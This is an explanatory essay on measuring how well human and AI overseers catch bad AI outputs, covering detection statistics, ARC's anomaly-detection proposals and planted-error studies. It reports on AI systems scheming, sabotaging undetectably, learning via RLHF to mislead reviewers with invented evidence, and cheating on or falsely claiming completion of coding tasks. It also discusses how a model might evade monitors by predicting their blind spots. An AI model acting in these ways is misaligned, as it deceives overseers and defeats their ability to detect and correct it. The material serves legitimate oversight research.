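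ARC suggests that even a very skilled tamperer, whether a robber or the AI itself, might be caught once in a trillion attempts, for example because one camera briefly shows an empty pedestal. If the developers could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the AI to lower it, they might get a vault that protects its cameras without having seen a sophisticated attempt.

The hope is that training against the detectable cases will also reduce the others. But if the estimated rate falls from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵, the AI may be tampering a thousand times less often, or it may be tampering as often as before and making a thousand times fewer mistakes. The estimate contains only the product ps, which is the same in both cases.

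### What the detector's firing rate reveals

The probability that C fires on a random output is the same as the flag rate in a spot-check:

q = ps + (1 − p)φ.

Suppose a dangerous assistant suggests a catastrophic action for one project in a thousand, so p = 10⁻³, and C catches one such action in a billion, so s = 10⁻⁹. This failure would be judgment-limited in a spot-check, because a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten catastrophic actions and C would almost certainly pass all of them. Getting at least one true flag with 95% probability would take about 3 trillion reviews.

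The rate of true flags is ps = 10⁻¹². If the false-alarm rate φ is 10⁻¹⁵, a harmless assistant sets off the detector once in 10¹⁵ outputs, and the dangerous one sets it off about a thousand times as often. An estimator accurate to within a factor of ten could tell them apart. If φ is 10⁻¹⁰, false alarms outnumber true flags by about a hundred to one, and the two assistants' firing rates differ by less than 1%.

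| Catch rate s | False-alarm rate φ | Firing rate, dangerous assistant (p = 10⁻³) | Firing rate, harmless assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.009 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.009 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 |
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 |

In the first row, the advantage J is only about 10⁻⁹, which is negligible for a spot-check. The method still works because the detector is a million times as likely to flag a catastrophic action as a harmless one. True flags outnumber false alarms whenever s/φ exceeds about 1/p, however small s is.

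A weak judge can therefore turn a judgment problem into a rare-event problem, but someone then has to estimate a probability of about 10⁻¹². ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested estimators only on single tokens with true probabilities no lower than about 10⁻⁹, and even those estimates were rough. Checking an estimator at 10⁻¹² would also be hard, because ten trillion runs would produce only about ten events to compare it with.

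Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions can easily produce estimates this small. ARC imagines a detector that in effect fires only when 20 features of the model are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is again only as reliable as the assumption that the features are independent.

### Where the conversion fails

Better estimation can't help in a region where J is exactly zero, because the firing rate there does not depend on p.

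However, the hardcore lemma only limits J to about 2ε, and a detector with s = 10⁻⁹ and φ = 10⁻¹⁵ easily satisfies that limit for any ordinary ε. The lemma would exclude such a detector only if ε were below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A proof that uses committees of about 1/ε² judges would have to assume that the question is hard even for a committee of more than 10¹⁸ judges. So ARC's method could in principle work inside a hardcore region, on outputs where every verdict looks like a guess.

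False alarms are a more ordinary obstacle. The worked example assumed that the assistant causes a catastrophe on one project in a thousand, but a deceptive assistant that tries to behave well during tests may slip up far less often. If it slips up on one test input in a billion, true flags outnumber false alarms only when s is at least a billion times φ. With s = 10⁻⁹, φ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸. ARC notes that the method fails if harmless models trigger false alarms more often than deceptive models slip up.

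The auditor also needs to know what rate to expect from a harmless assistant. Fiedler's experiments showed that an AI judge's error rates can vary considerably depending on which model's answers it judges. If φ is 10⁻¹⁰ for one harmless assistant and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for another, a 1% difference in firing rates is no evidence of danger.

The most serious failure occurs when the assistant can predict what the detector will miss. Suppose there are two ways to sabotage a bridge design, and C has a one-in-a-million chance of catching the first and no chance of catching the second. C's catch rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ if the assistant chooses between them at random, but zero if it always chooses the second, even though C and the list of possible sabotages are the same. An average catch rate over many kinds of catastrophe is therefore not enough, because the assistant chooses which kind to attempt.

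An assistant with imperfect knowledge could still be detected. If it chose the wrong method once in a thousand attempts, s would be 10⁻⁹ rather than zero. ARC similarly argues that a deceptive system will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. This reasoning does not apply if the assistant can check its choice with certainty, for instance by running an exact copy of the detector before it acts. A detector that makes fresh random choices each time, such as which part of a plan to test by experiment, would be harder to predict.

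### Using the detector as a monitor

If a weaker model can recognise catastrophic actions, the developers could run it on everything the assistant suggests. A commenter on ARC's post argued that this would solve most of the problem if the detector were a single quick pass through a weak model. A slower detector might justify ARC's more elaborate treatment, but it would be much harder to analyse. A model that reasons at length picks tokens one at a time and may run programs as it does so, and the commenter doubted that any of ARC's proposed methods could handle this process.

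One of the post's authors replied that monitoring can't give developers a model they have reason to think is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring lets them retrain the model when they catch it doing something catastrophic, but they may have no safe action to fall back on at that moment. The commenter agreed that this was an advantage of removing the danger beforehand. The author expected real detectors to combine neural networks with tools such as Python and the scientific literature. The author also thought that long reasoning would not be much harder to handle than a single pass, mainly because a single pass is probably very hard already.

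The commenter then pointed out that a detector that is too easy to fool would spoil training in either approach. The author agreed that the detector has to be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough.

A monitor with s = 10⁻⁶ would let through 999,999 catastrophic actions in every million, so it would be almost worthless. But if p is 10⁻³, the true-flag rate is 10⁻⁹, which an estimator might still be able to detect if φ is much lower. A monitor with s = 0.9 would stop nine catastrophic actions in ten. It would already be running when a rare trigger appeared, so nobody would have to predict the trigger's frequency. The commenter's objection is therefore convincing for good detectors that need little enough compute to run on every output, provided that blocking an action is safe. ARC's approach has a clearer purpose when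 the detector is weak, but that is also when it has to estimate the smallest rates.

Developers may eventually have to rely on weak detectors. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that even people who are optimistic about monitoring usually expect it to break down at some point, though he says nobody knows when. Humans would then be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even if an AI adviser they don't fully trust pointed it out.

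### Benign, or made to look benign

ARC proposes strengthening an imperfect detector by examining why an action looked harmless. The action may have been harmless, or the assistant may have selected it to look that way. ARC hopes to tell these cases apart by studying the assistant's internal computation, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced the idea with the vault example, where the aim is to tell whether a model predicts that the diamond will really stay or that someone will tamper with the cameras. If this worked, it could give the detector a positive catch rate on actions whose danger it can't recognise from the outside.

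Matolcsi describes the intended procedure in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), another post in his series on ARC. Researchers would collect many cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras and work out an explanation of why the cameras showed the diamond. During use, a program would compare the model's activations with that explanation and raise an alarm if they did not match.

Harmless events can also be new and cause false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the original cases, and the AI defeats it with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber used an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC expected them only in stranger cases. If false alarms make up one case in 10,000, they alone raise φ to 10⁻⁴, and the firing rate would not reveal a deceptive model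 that acts once in a billion inputs. An ARC researcher who commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* counted these false positives among the objections that worried them most.

ARC's suggested solution relies on half-finished tampering usually looking odd. If someone removes half the steps from a plan to tamper with two cameras, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Removing half the steps from an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi considered the idea clever but knew of no concrete way to implement it with ARC's explanations. The method can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If the robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's defence leaves some cameras working and others not.

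The phrase "the usual reason" is also a problem. A scheming AI may behave well throughout training because good behaviour helps it gain power later, then betray its developers for the same reason. Matolcsi saw no reason to expect a method to flag the betrayal as an anomaly without also flagging many harmless actions.

ARC often studied an easier version in which a slow, trusted model already gives the right answer, so an anomaly is any case where a faster model would answer differently. The task is to notice the difference without running the slow model. Matolcsi compares a strong chess program with a search through every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the program's activations to parts of the search. He therefore doubts that even a reliable slow detector would help much in building a fast one.

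Experiments have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors on models trained to behave differently depending on whether a prompt mentioned Alice or Bob. Some detectors separated the two kinds of case well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although the researchers had trained both models in the same way. Detection worked better when the activations for Alice and Bob were further apart, and they were closer together in Llama. A model trying to hide its reasons might keep the activations even closer together.

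In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how well a small set of trusted examples accounts for a new output, and treat a poor match as a sign of an anomaly. They avoid relying on distances between activations because a model can disguise them. This is a practical advance, but the method might also flag a harmless output that is unlike any of the trusted examples.

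The theory of mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress since 2024. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one, and that the work was "mostly on the back burner". ARC is first trying to explain why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives the same reason for spending little time recently on how to train models according to the causes of their good results. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

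## Finding out which limit a clean spot-check has hit

When an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs and flags none, the system may produce no bad outputs, the sample may have contained none, or the overseer may have read some bad outputs and passed them. The clean result doesn't show which, but it puts an upper bound on the product ps. By the 3/(ps) rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/(ns). For 1,000 outputs, that is 0.3% with a perfect overseer and 6% with one who catches one in 20 bad outputs.

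Statisticians call the version for a perfect overseer the rule of three. Lijo (2026) uses it in *Counting the Bandages* to work out how many error-free drafts people should see before they stop checking an AI model's work. If the overseer is imperfect, the auditor also needs to know s.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure s is to hide outputs with known flaws in the stream and count how many the overseer flags. If she catches 22 of 50, her catch rate is about 0.44, and the limit on p is 3/(1,000 × 0.44), or 0.7%. But with only 50 known flaws, the 95% confidence interval for s is 0.30 to 0.59. At s = 0.30, the limit on p rises to 1%. Since either estimate could be off, the auditor can claim this limit with about 92% confidence rather than 95%.

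The catch rate also limits how many bad outputs the overseer could have read and passed. At s = 0.44, she would miss all of six bad outputs only 3% of the time, so the sample probably contained no more than five. If she had caught none of the planted flaws, the sample could have contained any number of bad outputs. If she had caught all 50, she would almost certainly have noticed a similar flaw in the sample, so any such failures would be sampling-limited. No result can show that p is zero, because the system may still have a failure rarer than the limit.

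This average can hide differences between kinds of flaw. If the 22 she caught were all calculation errors and the 28 she missed were all security holes, her clean review is useful evidence about calculation errors but almost none about security holes. An auditor therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of flaw, and enough planted examples of each to estimate it.

Someone also has to confirm that each planted flaw is really a flaw. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges notice when a clinical note leaves out something the patient said. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Without those checks, they would have blamed some judges for approving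 notes that still contained the fact.

### Using a second reviewer

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, estimates the number of missed failures without planted errors. Two reviewers read the same outputs independently, and someone confirms their flags. If the first reviewer finds a bad outputs, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

ab/m.

The first reviewer caught m of the b bad outputs that the second reviewer found, a catch rate of m/b. Dividing a, the number of bad outputs the first reviewer found, by that rate gives an estimate of the total. With a = 30, b = 24 and m = 12, the catch rate is one half and the estimated total is 60. The two reviewers found 42 different bad outputs between them, so they missed about 18.

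If neither reviewer flags anything, the formula gives 0/0 and no estimate. But if the first reviewer passes everything and the second then finds six bad outputs, the auditor knows that the sample contained failures. The first reviewer caught none of those six, so their catch rate for flaws of that kind is probably below 40%.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose the sample in the example also contained 40 bad outputs with a flaw that neither reviewer could recognise. The values of a, b and m would not change, so the estimate would still be 60 when the true number was 100. The estimate is too high when reviewers specialise. If one checks only calculations and the other only citations, they rarely find the same flaw.

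AI reviewers share many blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The 11 systems he ranks caught between 30 and 71 errors each. If their misses had been independent, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all 11, but seven of the 100 did. He had created all seven by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Running the same general-purpose models three times found no additional errors, so a repeat run is a poor substitute for a second reviewer.

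### Re-judging what the overseer passed

Another test is to have a panel of specialists re-examine a random subsample of the passed outputs much more thoroughly. Suppose they spend a day on each of 100 outputs and find four bad ones. Then about 4% of the passed outputs are bad, or around 40 of the original 1,000. The overseer read all of these without objecting, so the failure is judgment-limited. This test can reveal kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant, as long as the specialists can recognise them.

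Having a panel review passed outputs is less useful for rare failures. If the panel finds nothing wrong in 100 of them, up to 3% of the passed outputs could still be bad. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 panel reviews.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applies a similar check to AI-drafted replies to patients. Healthcare staff had used 132 drafts and discarded 1,438. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so the staff's choices removed many errors but not all. Some subtle clinical errors, such as not escalating a patient's care when necessary, were about one percentage point more common in the used drafts. That is only one or two messages, and the checker can make mistakes.

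An auditor can sometimes wait for outcomes that might expose flaws no reviewer recognised, such as a program crashing, a borrower defaulting, or a patient with a clear scan developing cancer. But these outcomes may come too late to prevent the harm, and some bad outputs never cause anything that people can trace back to them.

### Measured catch rates

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores an AI judge had given to teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience saw the scores alongside the judge's explanations. They knew the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so their J was 0.34. On the five-point scale, they caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

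*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that requires the judge to name the same error as the expert who annotated the answer. The table shows how often human experts and the best of the tested AI models did this.

| Flawed material | Human experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
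| The subset of those arguments with the right verdict for the wrong reason | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban, a constructed language | 87% | 87% |

The human figures are not comparable across rows, because the medical one comes from a single clinician and the surgery one from a majority vote of three. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Scores were low on arguments with the right verdict because both people and models often overlooked bad reasoning when it led to the correct answer. Audits that check only conclusions would miss this kind of error too.

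Catch rates for AI reviewers of scientific papers vary even more. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the highest catch rates for one type of planted error, called "general issues", were 82% in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine learning papers. Two open-weight models built to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. The strongest systems missed between a quarter and nearly half of the subtlest errors. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60% of 90 planted errors. In a separate set of published papers, human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported.

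AI judges are especially bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI judge pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how reliably each version ranked the sound note higher. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. This weakness may be specific to AI, since Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

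### Planted errors and natural ones

A catch rate for planted errors may not apply to natural ones, because it depends partly on how subtle the researcher makes the errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI models quickly reached the top of the scale, and he had to make the errors subtler. As he acknowledges, nobody knows how his final set compares with natural mistakes in psychology papers.

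Planted errors are often easier to catch because the researcher has to be able to verify them. Dong and colleagues excluded any planted error that experts could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. One video also contained a natural error of that kind, which placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video without the AI judge's help, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge noticed the mistake. The 44% catch rate on planted errors therefore gives little idea of how these experts would do on errors outside their knowledge.

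Planting errors can also leave traces. Lijo had an AI model review short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. When the wrong figure came from another company in the same brief, so that the same number appeared twice, the reviewer caught it 89% of the time. It caught other kinds of wrong figure between 44% and 67% of the time. Lijo also planned a comparison with natural mistakes but couldn't make it, because the model that wrote the briefs made none in 140 attempts.

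Even if each planted error is realistic, the mix of errors may not be. Suppose a judge catches 90% of altered facts and 10% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives s = 0.5. But Fox and colleagues cite audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written clinical notes. If the share is 80%, the judge's catch rate in use is only 0.26. An auditor who knows the natural mix can weight the catch rates by it, but measuring the mix requires a judge who can recognise every kind of error.

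### Rare failures are easier to miss

People are worse at noticing something when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using searches that resembled baggage screening. Their participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect when people search medical images and when they watch for hazards while driving.

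The effect also occurs among professionals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggested that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening.

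Researchers disagree about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments people had developed a habit of answering "no" too quickly. People may also become less willing to flag anything. False alarms would then fall along with the catch rate, so J would fall less than s.

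More reviewers don't necessarily help, because rarity affects all of them in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more than a typical student, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common.

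An audit that plants many errors may therefore overstate s. Adding 50 planted flaws to 1,000 outputs makes about 5% of the stream bad, perhaps many times the natural rate. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images they wanted labelled, but varied it in a separate set of images on which participants received feedback. Raising the share in the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the images to be labelled too, but increased false alarms. This suggests a way to improve an overseer's catch rate, but it also means a heavily planted test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Planting 50 flaws at a more realistic rate of one in 200 would take 10,000 reviews.

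If the overseer in the worked example catches 44% of flaws in the test but only 22% in ordinary use, the limit on p doubles to 1.4%. The drop may be larger for the rarest failures, because rarity makes a failure harder to judge as well as harder to sample. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At these rates, players checking 10,000 bags would find an item that appears in 1% of bags about 92 times, but an item that appears in 0.1% fewer than three times, so making the item ten times rarer reduces the number of finds by a factor of 34.

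An AI reviewer can show a similar effect. In one part of Lijo's experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it corrected all 12. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it checked much less and let nine of the 12 through. It corrected every wrong figure whose line it looked up, so it missed errors only because it didn't look. The prompt had told the reviewer how much each check and each missed error would cost, so it was partly following instructions when it chose how much to check. Lijo also tested only one reviewer model.

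### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Once the auditor has a rough idea of s and p, the remaining question is how to spend the review time. With B hours in total and e hours per output, the overseer can review B/e outputs. The expected number of bad outputs she finds is

(B/e) · p · r · s(e),

where s(e) is her catch rate when she spends e hours on each output, and r is the factor by which the auditor's selection raises the share of bad outputs above p. Random sampling has r = 1.

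Suppose the auditor has 100 hours, and the overseer catches 5% of bad outputs in six-minute reviews and 60% in one-hour reviews. If a fraction p of outputs is bad, the short reviews find 50p bad outputs on average and the long ones find 60p.

| Review length | Outputs reviewed | Finds at p = 0.1 | Finds at p = 10⁻⁶ | Finds at p = 10⁻⁶ with r = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 1,000 | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
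| One hour | 100 | 6 | 0.00006 | 0.6 |

Longer reviews find more bad outputs in the same total time only if the catch rate rises faster than the time per review. Here the time increases tenfold and the catch rate twelvefold, so the longer reviews find slightly more. The difference grows if someone has to confirm each flag. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and an hour to confirm each flag, the short reviews find about 33p bad outputs within the 100 hours and the long ones about 57p.

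In some tasks, quick reviews do better. Lijo models checking as a search in which a flaw takes κ hours to find on average, so that

s(e) = 1 − e^(−e/κ),

where the e being raised to a power is the mathematical constant 2.718. Each extra minute then adds less to the catch rate than the one before, and the shortest reviews find the most flaws per hour. Lijo's AI reviewer roughly followed this pattern. It caught 32% of the wrong figures when it could look up one line per brief, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If one brief in ten contains a wrong figure, 900 lookups would find about 29 wrong figures at one lookup per brief, but only 10 at nine per brief. The quick checks would also leave about 61 wrong figures in the briefs that the reviewer passed.

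The formula does not fit tasks where the overseer needs time to understand an output before she can find flaws in it. A flaw that takes an hour to notice has a catch rate of zero in a six-minute review, however many outputs she reads. Time pressure can affect professionals in this way. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, including weaker ones. An auditor can measure s(e) directly by planting the same kinds of flaw in outputs and varying the review time.

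When bad outputs are common but s is low, money is usually best spent on raising s, through more time, better tools or a more expert judge. At p = 10⁻⁶, only raising r can make a large enough difference. If the auditor could select outputs so that one in 100 was bad, r would be 10,000, and a perfect judge who needed six minutes per output would find about ten bad ones in 100 hours.

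## Audit design when outputs cannot be judged

Developers often train a system on verdicts from the same kinds of people or models that later audit it. Training then removes the errors these judges notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the share of remaining errors that auditors catch can fall while the system appears to improve.

Suppose one output in ten is bad. Half of the bad outputs have an obvious flaw, which the overseer catches 90% of the time, and half have a subtler flaw, which she catches 5% of the time, so her overall catch rate s is 0.475. If training removes 90% of the obvious flaws and 5% of the subtle ones, the base rate p falls from 10% to about 5%. But s falls to 0.13, because nine tenths of the remaining bad outputs have the subtle flaw. The rate of true flags, ps, therefore drops by a factor of about seven while the rate of bad outputs only roughly halves, and an auditor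 who assumed that s had stayed the same would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### An experiment with human reviewers

Training may not reduce p at all if the system learns to replace obvious errors with convincing ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first to earn higher predicted ratings.

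The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They tried two training signals for this task, one based on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest of a benchmark's tests. This reward was meant to imitate human reviewers, who mostly wrote two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

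Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| Task and training signal | Catch rate s, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after | J if half the outputs were wrong |
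|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 59%, 35% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 0.14, −0.17 |
| Questions, general preferences | 53%, 30% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 0.18, 0.04 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70%, 52% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 0.37, 0.09 |

The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column is calculated from the error rates, and the true values of J depend on how many outputs were wrong. An auditor who had calibrated the reviewers before training would expect higher values of J than these and misread the results.

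The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a reviewer wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused much of the damage.

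The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, two tasks and short time limits, so the effect may differ in size for current systems and reviewers with more time. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test set about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

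Wen and colleagues point out that developers can usually discover a bad training signal by spot-checking a few outputs, but that this may fail when the outputs have become more misleading to people, including the developers.

### When AI systems do the safety research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), applies this concern to plans for AI agents to take over AI safety research. Under such a plan, today's agents would help people estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate were reassuring, developers would release that model and use it to help assess its successor.

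The paper argues that having agents do the research could go badly wrong even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. Some of the research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a model's honesty in an artificial test reveals about its behaviour in use. Training the agents on human approval would concentrate their errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

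Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect a low catch rate. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model that it is in a test. They can also produce more research than people have time to review, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Later work exposes such errors in most fields, but here they might be discovered only after developers had released a dangerous model.

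Wen and colleagues' results support the claim about human approval, but the other reasons rest mainly on examples and conjecture. Many errors by current agents are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. The argument is also much weaker for tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a theorem.

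### More samples and more reviewers

A larger sample adds almost no information when J is close to zero, though storing the outputs may be worthwhile in case a better judge can re-examine them later.

Adding reviewers raises J only if their errors differ, and only in regions where they are not all at chance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far the errors of people and AI models overlap. They collected 416 people's answers to 3,957 questions, on tasks that included spotting unsafe plans, detecting deception and checking facts. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

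The human groups were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of questions, only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, and both were wrong on about 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%, so their errors overlapped considerably.

Errors overlapped even more between two AI models. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. An auditor who already has one AI judge may therefore gain more from adding people than from adding a second model. But the study deliberately used questions that were difficult for AI models, so these figures do not describe an ordinary stream of outputs.

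Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time. In practice, an auditor needs a rule for choosing, such as taking the more confident answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and judges. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the better source alone.

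An auditor can instead use disagreements to choose which outputs to send to an expert. On this set of questions, an expert who correctly settled every case where exactly one side was right would raise accuracy to 78%, but would have to review 28% of the questions. The expert would not see errors on which people and Sonnet agreed. This approach also requires an expert who can recognise the right answer, and the auditor may not have one.

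### Breaking a task into parts

A reviewer who cannot judge a long argument as a whole may still be able to check each step. A procedure that combines many such checks belongs to a stronger class of judges, and its J may be well above zero even when the reviewer's J for the whole argument is not.

Suppose an argument has 50 steps, and a bad argument has a flaw in exactly one. The reviewer catches a flawed step 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound step 1% of the time. If any objection counts as a flag on the whole argument, s is 0.88, but φ is 0.39 because false alarms accumulate across the steps, so J is about 0.48. Reducing false alarms to one sound step in 1,000 would raise J to 0.76. Reviewing each step separately takes 50 reviews per output, plus the work of dividing the output into steps. The method also fails if every step is sound but the argument leaves out something important.

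Shi and colleagues tested a version in which Gemini divided a question into smaller tasks, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the others to people. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini got right on its own, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong. Accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong is the closest measure to a catch rate for its errors.

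On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. A simpler form of help, in which Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, had a similar effect. People's accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's.

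These comparisons are observational, and each kind of help used a different model, so they do not show which part of the method caused the decline. They do show that overall accuracy can rise while the catch rate on the AI system's errors falls, so an auditor should measure that rate separately.

### Criticism and debate

Another AI model can also criticise an output, and the overseer then checks the flaws it reports. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The debate is meant to narrow the disagreement to one step that the person can judge. Both methods let a person check a claimed flaw, which is often easier than finding one. But they can also lower J if a model argues persuasively for a false objection.

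Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues note that most tests of AI assistance for human reviewers do not include subtle, misleading errors. A critic that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help with those that remain after training.

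The kind of information people receive may also matter. Shi and colleagues describe work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them advice. Both approaches still take time, and in Shi and colleagues' experiment, spending much longer on a question did not consistently improve accuracy.

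### Combining correlated evidence

Even if people judge every part correctly, they may combine the parts wrongly. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, all ten would be misleading only once in ten billion cases. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and are misleading whenever it is false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%.

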